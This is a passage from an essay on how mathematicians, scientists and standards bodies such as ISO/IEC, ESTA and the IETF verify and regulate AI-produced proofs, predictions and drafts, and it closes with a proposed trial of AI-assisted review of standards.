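The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis, will take longer. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance. Fukui argues that the institute wrote these rules for a time when nobody could check correctness directly. He is right that mathematicians can now do so, but the wait does little harm, because they can use the theorem in the meantime.

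Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, has himself had work rejected. In 2026 he sent a journal a claimed proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the error, because claimed proofs of this problem nearly always contain one, and advised him to write the proof in Lean with the help of AI. He did, and discovered that his sixty pages had skipped a step he could not prove. The reviewer was right and had recommended a fair test, though the episode began like a Galileo story, with an outsider making a bold claim and a reviewer refusing to read it.

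Some of the people who know Lean best urge others to slow down. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI but are "deeply concerned" by calls to translate all mathematics into formal language as quickly as possible. They think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### Proteins, weather and mammograms

A proof checker cannot verify a claim about a protein or a storm, so empirical scientists have to compare AI's output with observations. Biologists set up such a comparison long before they needed it for AI. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The test is blind because the organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published.

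Noble (2026), in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, mentions the contest that AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, won in 2020. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and find the percentage P of units that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average,

(P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4.

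AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable with a laboratory measurement. They announced the results on 30 November 2020, and hardly anyone disputed them. There was almost no delay between the claim and its confirmation, because AlphaFold's accuracy first became public through the test itself. But the contest covered only around a hundred proteins, and AlphaFold's database now contains more than 200 million predicted shapes. A biologist who relies on an unusual shape still has reason to measure it.

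Weather forecasts can be tested every day against weather that nobody knew when the forecasts were made. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather. It typically predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. In November 2022, researchers at Huawei reported that their model had outperformed the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre began running its own AI model as part of its daily service 27 months later, on 25 February 2025. According to Uzwyshyn, the centre's AI model outperforms its physics-based model by up to a fifth on many measures and uses about a thousandth of the computing power.

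The centre kept the old model running alongside the AI. Uzwyshyn notes that the AI smooths the weather too much and, without constraints, can predict negative rainfall. Running both lets forecasters compare two methods that work differently, as Hacking's colleague did to test the dots in his micrographs.

Testing AI in breast screening took years because of the nature of the disease. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software rated the risk of cancer, and usually only one radiologist read the images unless the rating was in the highest class. Interim results in August 2023 showed that screening with AI found more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

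Those results could not show whether women were better off. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding more of those does not help women. A better sign is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, often because screening missed them. Counting them meant waiting about two years after the last woman's screening.

In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 12 per cent fewer with AI. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(82 + 93), or 13, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The trial was designed to test whether AI was no more than 20 per cent worse, and the result met that standard narrowly, since the data were compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval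 cancers to 18 per cent more. Screening with AI produced no more false alarms than screening by two radiologists.

The researchers also reported that screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. The figure is

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers),

or 338 ÷ 420 with AI and 262 ÷ 355 without. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, the figure would still have been 78.4 per cent. The trial is good evidence that AI can save radiologists' time safely, and weaker evidence that it saves lives.

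| Result | Announced | What settled the question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | machine-checked proof, 2005 | 29 years |
| Kepler conjecture | August 1998 | machine-checked proof, 2014 | 16 years |
| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | blind contest | none |
| AI weather models | November 2022 | comparison with later weather; daily use from February 2025 | 27 months |
| AI in breast screening | August 2023 (interim) | count of interval cancers, January 2026 | 29 months |
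| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | Lean and independent checkers | 1 day |

The 27-month figure for weather is an adoption lag, because forecasters spent most of that time building a dependable service. The other figures are confirmation lags, although most people accepted the four-colour theorem long before 2005. None of the delays since 2020 seems to have come from a refusal to examine evidence.

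### Where checking is expensive

Most research has no cheap and decisive test. Uzwyshyn describes an AI system that in 2023 proposed 380,000 new crystals as stable enough to exist. A robot laboratory tried to make 58 of them in 17 days and reported 41 successes, and other chemists then questioned how many it had really made. At that speed, trying all of them would take

380,000 ÷ 58 × 17 ≈ 111,000 days,

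or about 300 years.

Institutions that receive papers have a similar problem. arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* called the limit a stopgap and complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". *Times Higher Education* reported that submissions still rose to 42,152 that month. A cap on individuals can't stop many people from submitting one paper each, and it restricts careful and careless authors alike. The rule is crude, but unlike the decree of 1616, it doesn't restrict what people can say.

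Funders have done the same. The US National Institutes of Health decided in 2025 to limit each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

Journals mostly regulate who is responsible for a text. In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Nature* decided that a language model cannot be an author and that researchers must report using one. *Science* banned AI-generated text, then relaxed the ban later that year. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for the contents of their papers and reviews.

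Rules like these discourage carelessness but don't show whether a result is true. Noble finds that few journals and conferences insist on rigorous tests of the AI models that researchers use. They typically ask only for a model's accuracy and sometimes for an explanation of how it works. Reviewers can't rebuild the model, so they have to trust the paper's description. Specialists have written more demanding checklists, including one for medical imaging, but researchers have only recently begun to use them. By this standard, many journals are too lenient with AI.

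An obvious solution is to let AI do the reviewing. Baig, Joren and Benton tested part of this idea in *TASTE*, published in August 2026. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Someone who guessed would get 50 per cent on average, with a typical error of

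√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 5 percentage points,

so the best model was only about two typical errors better than guessing. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The experts' own choices are also only predictions about which research will be useful, so the test measures agreement with experts and not whether the models can spot good research. Still, an editor has little reason yet to let a model choose between proposals.

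### How AI differs from a telescope

Galileo's telescope showed him points of light near Jupiter, and he had to supply the argument that they were moons. AI can supply both a result and an argument for it. Even a convincing argument adds little independent support when it comes from the same system, because whatever caused an error in the result may also have affected the argument. Readers are used to treating a well-written argument as a sign of careful thought, and AI makes that sign much less reliable.

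AI models also change faster than people can calibrate them. An observer could measure a telescope's power with Galileo's two-circle test, and the result held for as long as the lenses stayed the same. AI companies release new models every few months, and Wang's results show that a newer model is not always better at a particular task. This matters little for weather models, which forecasters can quickly retest on past weather, but it is a serious problem in medicine. Nearly five years passed between the Swedish trial's first screenings and its final results, long enough for the software's makers to replace the version tested.

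The same tool can produce the claims and overwhelm the people who check them. If reviewers have H hours, each check takes c hours and N papers arrive, they can check a share of at most

H ÷ (N × c).

When AI doubles the number of claims (N), the share that can be checked halves unless the effort of checking each one (c) also falls. In formal mathematics c has fallen enormously, which is why hundreds of AI-written proofs are manageable there. It has hardly fallen for crystals or clinical claims. Ting and colleagues quote the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who complained long before AI that hypotheses arrive in a flood and that verifying each one is very costly. Clavius did not have this problem with the telescope, because he had only one short book to check and could spend months on it.

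Researchers also began using AI before most institutions had rules for it. The Jesuits confirmed Jupiter's moons when only a handful of telescopes could show them, whereas scientists had already listed ChatGPT as an author on papers by the time *Nature* made its rule. Institutions are mostly trying to regulate a tool already in wide use, and few can stop anyone from using it.

### Illusions of understanding

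In March 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett published the best-known warning about AI in research in *Nature*. They fear that scientists will produce more but understand less, without noticing. A researcher whose AI model predicts something well may wrongly believe that she understands why it happens. She may think she is exploring every hypothesis when she is exploring only those that can be tested with AI. She may also think the tool is neutral, although it reflects the views of the people who made it and supplied its data. If a whole field adopts the same tools, they expect the field to become a "monoculture" that is more vulnerable to error.

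Noble shares some of these worries. She points out that scientists accept a wrong answer from an opaque model more easily if it fits their hypothesis, as Blondlot's colleagues accepted brighter sparks. She also cites a study in which people who used AI more did worse on critical thinking, but this is a correlation, and people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more.

Ting and colleagues offer a partial answer. They treat understanding as a practical skill, which people can have to different degrees, of using their knowledge and tools reliably to reach scientific aims. Twenty years ago some astronomers dismissed computer simulations as not "real" theory, but astronomers now use them routinely and check them against observations. The history of the microscope supports this view, since biologists learned a great deal with it before Abbe explained how it forms an image. But this answer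 mainly addresses the worry about shallow explanations. Ting and colleagues also worry that researchers will drift towards whatever questions AI makes easy, and skilled users may drift as readily as anyone else.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that people can accept a result from AI while knowing that they don't understand it. Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered the argument. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page guide, written with the help of several AI models, but it still relies on thirteen assumptions that it does not prove. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between a certified theorem and one that people understand. Mathematicians have proposed a joint project to write a readable proof, but Fukui notes that explaining somebody else's theorem earns them very little professional credit.

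## AI tools in standards work

In 2025 and 2026, several standards bodies decided how far their members may use AI to help write standards, and their decisions differed widely. Mathematicians can use a theorem that nobody fully understands if a computer has checked its proof, but no computer can check whether a standard, such as the size of a sheet of paper, is the one a body's members want.

### How committees write a standard

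The national members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) send experts to technical committees. Many of the experts work for companies. When somebody proposes a new standard, the committee's members vote on whether to take it up. A small group writes a draft and circulates it to the committee, then answers the members' comments and revises the text. Then the members vote on the result.

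Under shared ISO and IEC rules, a draft passes the main ballot if at least two-thirds of the committee members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. A vote against counts only if the member gives technical reasons. If 30 committee members vote, 22 for and 8 against, the draft fails because 27 per cent of the votes are against it. If one of the eight gave no technical reasons, that vote is excluded, leaving 7 of 29 votes against, or 24 per cent, and the draft passes.

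People could use AI at any of these stages. A proposer can use it to search for earlier work, an editor to write clauses, and a secretary to transcribe meetings or sort comments. A member who dislikes a draft but has no technical reasons to oppose it could also have AI write some in a minute, which in the example would be enough to block the standard.

### What ISO and IEC allow

ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026), a notice from the American member of ISO, announced the current rules on 29 June 2026. They are version 2.0 of IEC and ISO's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and they sort tools by who holds the licence. Individual tools are those an expert obtains alone, whether free, open-source or through a paid subscription. A national member can also license a tool for its experts, and the central offices of ISO and IEC provide some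 themselves, such as the software built into their drafting platform. The guidance gives six examples of use:

| Use | Individual tool | National member's tool | ISO or IEC tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, transcribing or translating meetings | no | yes | yes |
| Brainstorming and research | yes | yes | yes |
| Drafting emails, with confidential data protected | yes | yes | yes |
| Editing or formatting the text of a draft | no | maybe | yes |
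| Making or editing charts of research data in a draft | no | maybe | yes |
| Translating a draft to help people understand it | no | maybe | yes |

"Maybe" means that the answer depends on pilots that national members are running and on what ISO and IEC decide afterwards. Before licensing a tool, a national member has to verify that using it complies with copyright law, that the tool handles confidential material securely, and that nobody will train AI models on what experts type into it.

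Some rules apply to every tool. Experts must check AI output and may not use AI to replace their attendance, participation or decisions. A secretary may record a meeting only after telling everyone and hearing no objection, and any speaker can ask for the recording to stop while they talk. The secretary should preferably destroy the recording once the committee has approved the minutes.

An expert who uses her own paid chatbot to fix a clumsy sentence in a draft breaks the rules, but she may make the same edit with a tool that ISO provides, even if both products run the same model and return the same sentence. The ban therefore can't rest on a belief that AI edits badly. IEC (2024) gave the legal reason in a note to its earlier guidance, which is that rights under an individual's or a company's licence might not pass to IEC. An expert who uploads a draft may also be giving a software company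 confidential text that somebody else owns. ISO and its members also have money at stake, because they sell standards.

These are good reasons for a rule about online chatbots, but they apply less well when the expert runs an open-source model on her own laptop with the network switched off. The text stays on the laptop, so confidentiality is safe, but the guidance still counts the model as an individual tool and forbids the edit. The risk of leaks therefore doesn't explain the whole ban. Doubts about who owns the output might justify forbidding offline use too, and one simple rule is easier to follow than a long list of exceptions.

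The earlier rules were stricter, especially at ISO. In October 2024 IEC already allowed AI text in its documents if it came from a tool provided by the IEC's own office. In March 2025 ISO, which had no licensed tools, banned AI text and images from all its content, "either internally or externally". An expert could use a translation program on background reading but not on a draft, even just to understand it. Fifteen months later ISO had adopted IEC's position, and both had made it possible to use tools from national members. The visible change is that licences now exist, though tests may also have played a part. ISO said in 2025 that it was still testing what was available, but the new guidance reports no test results.

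### ESTA's ban

ESTA is an American trade association that writes standards for stage and entertainment equipment. Its *Policy on the use of Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)* (2026), approved on 28 January, forbids participants to use AI for the content of a draft, for an opinion in a public review, or to support a vote. They also may not give a draft to an AI model "for any purpose whatsoever", regardless of any licence.

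ESTA's reason is that reliance on AI undermines the "fundamentally human aspects of knowledge assimilation and interpretive judgment". It lists bias among the human qualities that AI detracts from, whereas ISO and IEC name avoiding bias as one of their principles. Bias can be useful in standards work. A theatre owner and a hoist maker should favour their own interests when they comment on a standard for hoists, because the committee needs to know what each of them can accept. If both submit opinions written by a model, the committee may learn what the model's makers consider reasonable but little about theatres.

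The argument is much stronger for votes than for facts. Suppose a public comment points out that a formula in a draft gives the wrong breaking load for a steel cable. The formula is wrong whoever noticed it, but under the policy, ESTA would dismiss the comment as "non-responsive" if it found that AI had written it. A committee that follows the policy strictly would then have to find the mistake again by itself. The policy's benefits do not seem to justify the risk of missing such a mistake in a standard for equipment that hangs over people's heads.

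Enforcement is a further problem. ESTA relies mainly on trust, but also uses detection software to look for "AI fingerprints". Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments contain AI text, and the software detects 80 of them but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 900. Then 18 of the 98 flagged comments, nearly one in five, contain no AI text. If only 20 of the 1,000 contain AI text, the software flags about 16 of those and 20 of the others, so most of the flags are wrong. The numbers are invented, but they show why a flag should only start an inquiry. ESTA does ask for an explanation first and allows appeals, which will clear some people, but someone who wrote every word alone may find that hard to prove.

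### The argument in the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical rules of the internet. Anybody can join its mailing lists and propose a text, called an Internet-Draft. A chair decides from the discussion, rather than by counting votes, when a group has reached "rough consensus".

On 7 February 2026 Nick Hilliard complained on the general IETF list about "AI slop", meaning emails that looked pasted from a chatbot, contained bad mistakes, and led to oddly polite replies when somebody objected. His main concern was that a sender can produce such an email "within seconds", while the people who know the subject have to spend time reading and answering it themselves. If 200 subscribers each spend three minutes on a message, that adds up to ten hours. Kathleen Moriarty (2026), in *Re: AI slop “contributions” to IETF working groups*, replied that she tells her students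 she cannot be the first person to read their assignments.

Bob Hinden suggested that authors should have to disclose AI use in Internet-Drafts, though not in emails. John Levine (2026) was willing to ask for disclosure, but replied in the same thread that the people whose drafts suffer most from AI will lie about it, because they can't follow the rules in English or because an employer pays them a bonus for each published document. Phillip Hallam-Baker argued that the IETF might have to refuse drafts written with AI on copyright grounds, because someone who writes a prompt has no idea whether the output infringes anyone's rights.

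Later in the year, two participants disagreed over a message. Chong Feng, who is not a native speaker of English, had used AI to express ideas worked out beforehand. Stephen Farrell, of Trinity College Dublin, recognised the AI style and stopped replying. They then wrote about their disagreement in *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026), each taking a section. Farrell notes having used no AI, while Feng used a personal AI agent.

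Farrell lists signs of AI text, such as excessive praise for the previous message and long "walls of text". Farrell is more disturbed by another sign, that people using AI seldom ask what somebody meant. This may be because the model responds to only one possible meaning. Farrell concludes that a reader who can't tell whether a person is behind a message can only treat it like spam.

Feng describes a routine that addresses part of this. AI scans the mailbox for relevant threads, but Feng reads the original messages and decides what to think before asking for a draft in English. Feng then checks whether the draft "says what I meant", often over several rounds, because the model's drafts tend to hedge between positions. Feng justifies the rule "humans originate, AI executes" by claiming that AI can't produce new ideas. That claim has become less credible since AI began proving open theorems,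 and Feng admits that testing an argument with AI can change the position itself. But the routine doesn't depend on the claim. It works as long as Feng can defend the message without AI, even if AI supplied one of its ideas.

Farrell and Feng summarise the differing replies on the list without naming who wrote them. Some people said a ban would not work, and others wanted a code of conduct, with bans for people who breached it. One person compared disclosure labels to cookie banners, which are so common that nobody reads them. Another pointed out that well-connected people with good English have always had an easier time, and that AI might change this. Somebody else valued being able to recognise a colleague's "voice" after years of email and knowing how far to trust it. Someone also suggested publishing instructions that participants could feed to their AI agents, such as putting the main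 point first.

Farrell and Feng recommend forming a position before using AI, checking that the output matches that position, being open about the method, and letting others ask about it politely. They disagree on whether it would be good or bad if AI text became impossible to recognise. Their conclusion reads, in full, "It's too early to say really." The current version of their text dates from 6 August 2026 and expires on 7 February 2027. It remains their own text, and the IETF has no general policy on AI in discussions. The IRTF, its sister organisation for research, requires authors of documents to disclose significant amounts of AI text, but they need not disclose help with grammar or translation. RASPRG, an IRTF group that studies how people make standards, quotes this rule in the notes of a November 2025 panel.

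### How much anyone has measured

Mark Nottingham wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, his slides for a July 2026 IETF meeting, that AI-generated drafts were "flooding" working groups and that some participants appeared to be bots, but he gave no counts. Half of the slides present AI tools he built for the IETF, so he is not an opponent of AI. The problem is probably real, because several experienced people have independently made the same complaint, but nobody can tell from their reports whether AI generates one message in five or one in fifty.

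Undisclosed use is even harder to measure, because AI text that no one suspects is never counted. APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a post on the blog of the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, raises the same problem: "If such use is not disclosed, how would we know?" The quarrel between Farrell and Feng is one of the few cases in which a reader suspected AI and the sender confirmed it. It shows that readers sometimes guess right, but not how often they miss AI text.

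There is just as little evidence that AI tools help. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages, is fairly open to AI. Its *Call for Participation in AI Driven Web Standards Specification Community Group* (2025) invited people to develop AI systems for drafting and evaluating specifications. The W3C Advisory Board's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026) recommends AI for writing demonstrations and tests, finding gaps in a standard and suggesting names. It also warns of subtle falsehoods and of a "second-hand burdening" of readers, much as Hilliard did. Like the ISO and IEC guidance and the ESTA policy, it is based on judgement and contains no measurements. None of these bodies has published a comparison of committees that used AI with committees that didn't.

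### An observation and an agreement

When Halley and Hevelius compared their sights in 1679, they both wanted the angle between two stars, and the sky had only one answer to give. A committee is often in a different position. Most of the world uses A4 paper, which follows an ISO standard. If a sheet with sides *a* and *b* is to keep its shape when somebody cuts it in half, then

b ÷ a = a ÷ (b ÷ 2), so b ÷ a = √2 ≈ 1.41.

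This part is mathematics, and a computer could check it. But somebody had to choose the size of the sheet that the series starts from, which is one square metre. American letter paper is a different size, and it isn't wrong. No instrument could have discovered the right size of paper, because there was no right size until people agreed on one.

Testing an instrument therefore settles only part of the question. If two unrelated models recommend the same wording, that may be evidence that the wording is clear, but not that the Brazilian member accepts it. A member who votes for a text without understanding it has agreed to very little, and the problem appears later, when manufacturers in its country find that they can't or won't comply. Someone also has to be able to explain years later what a clause was meant to require, since regulators often build standards into binding rules. Copyright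 and confidentiality matter too. A company will not share its test data with a committee if a rival's chatbot may be trained on them.

Most of the restrictions that standards bodies place on AI concern who agrees to a text and who owns it, and a more accurate model would not remove them. It is therefore a mistake to equate these bodies with Cremonini. But concerns about agreement and ownership can also become a convenient excuse, because standards contain many factual claims about loads, temperatures and test procedures, which can be wrong even when everyone has agreed to them. ESTA's rule against showing a draft to AI for any purpose comes closest to Cremonini's refusal to look, because it stops a participant from using AI even to find an error that she would then check by hand.

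### Where AI works like an instrument

The comparison with a telescope fits best when AI directs people to something they can check for themselves. Contradictions are the simplest case. If one clause requires a cable to carry 10 amps and another requires the same cable to carry 16, anybody can read both clauses and confirm the conflict in a minute, without trusting or understanding the model that found it.

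The ISO and IEC guidance would have benefited from such a check. It tells experts not to feed AI tools "any IEC and/or copyrighted work", and the Japanese Standards Association, which translated it, noted that the word "ISO" seems to be missing. The introduction lists three possible answers for each use (yes, no and maybe), but the annex lists only yes and no, then uses all three. The items in one list are labelled a, 2, 3, d. These errors are harmless here, but a missing word could matter in a standard for medical equipment.

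AI tools are also suited to searching the record. *ietf-llm*, one of Nottingham's tools, gathers a working group's drafts, emails and minutes so that a language model can answer questions about them. A participant can ask what objections people raised two years ago and then open the original emails. The answer may omit something, which is harder to notice than a false quotation, so the tool is safer for finding an argument than for establishing that nobody made it.

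Committees could also use AI to look for gaps in a test method. Suppose a draft requires laboratories to dry a sample at 80°C and weigh it, but doesn't give a drying time. Each laboratory's results are consistent, but they differ from those of other laboratories. The two kinds of scatter combine as aiming and scale errors did in star measurements, so a typical scatter of 1 milligram within a laboratory and 3 milligrams between laboratories gives a total of about 3.2 milligrams. If a model flags the missing drying time, and adding it reduces the scatter between laboratories to 1 milligram, the total falls to about 1.4 milligrams. The committee can test the AI's suggestion through ordinary independent replication, with several laboratories following both the old text and the new one and comparing the scatter.

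Checking AI output takes time even in standards work. In the RASPRG panel, Jaime Jiménez, who chairs an IETF group and had tried language models on one of its drafts, said errors were hard to spot and that AI agents compound them. If each warning takes *c* minutes to check and a share *p* of the warnings is correct, people spend an average of *c* ÷ *p* minutes for every real error they find. At six minutes a warning, that is 12 minutes if half are correct and an hour if one in ten is. An hour may be worth spending to find a dangerous error but not a misplaced comma.

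### A trial

A committee could find out in a few months whether this is worthwhile. It would copy 40 new drafts and have an outsider plant ten errors in each copy, such as contradictions, wrong units and missing steps in test methods. The outsider would keep the list of errors sealed, as LIGO did with its false signal. The drafts need to be new because a model may have been trained on published standards and their later corrections. Experts would review 20 of the drafts, chosen at random, as usual. The experts reviewing the other 20 would also get a list of warnings from one fixed version of a licensed model.

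Suppose normal review finds 60 per cent of the 200 planted errors in its drafts, and review with AI finds 75 per cent. Chance would typically produce a difference of about

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 4.6 percentage points,

so a gap of 15 points would be convincing. It would be somewhat less so if a few unusually good or bad reviewers accounted for it, since errors in the same draft share the same readers. The organisers should count the hours on both sides, and decide before the start how many extra hours an additional error is worth.

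Planted errors may be easier for a model to find than natural ones, so judges should also examine every other passage that either group marks as wrong, without knowing whether a person or the model marked it first. The IETF could run such a trial most easily because its drafts are public. ISO and IEC could add one to the pilots their members are already running.

The same trial could test part of ESTA's objection. After the review, the organisers could ask each expert to explain, without using AI, what several important clauses require and whom they would affect. If experts who received the warnings explained the clauses worse, that would be the first evidence for ESTA's fear that AI weakens understanding. If they did as well or better, ESTA could still keep AI out of opinions and votes, but it would need another reason for refusing AI help with proofreading.
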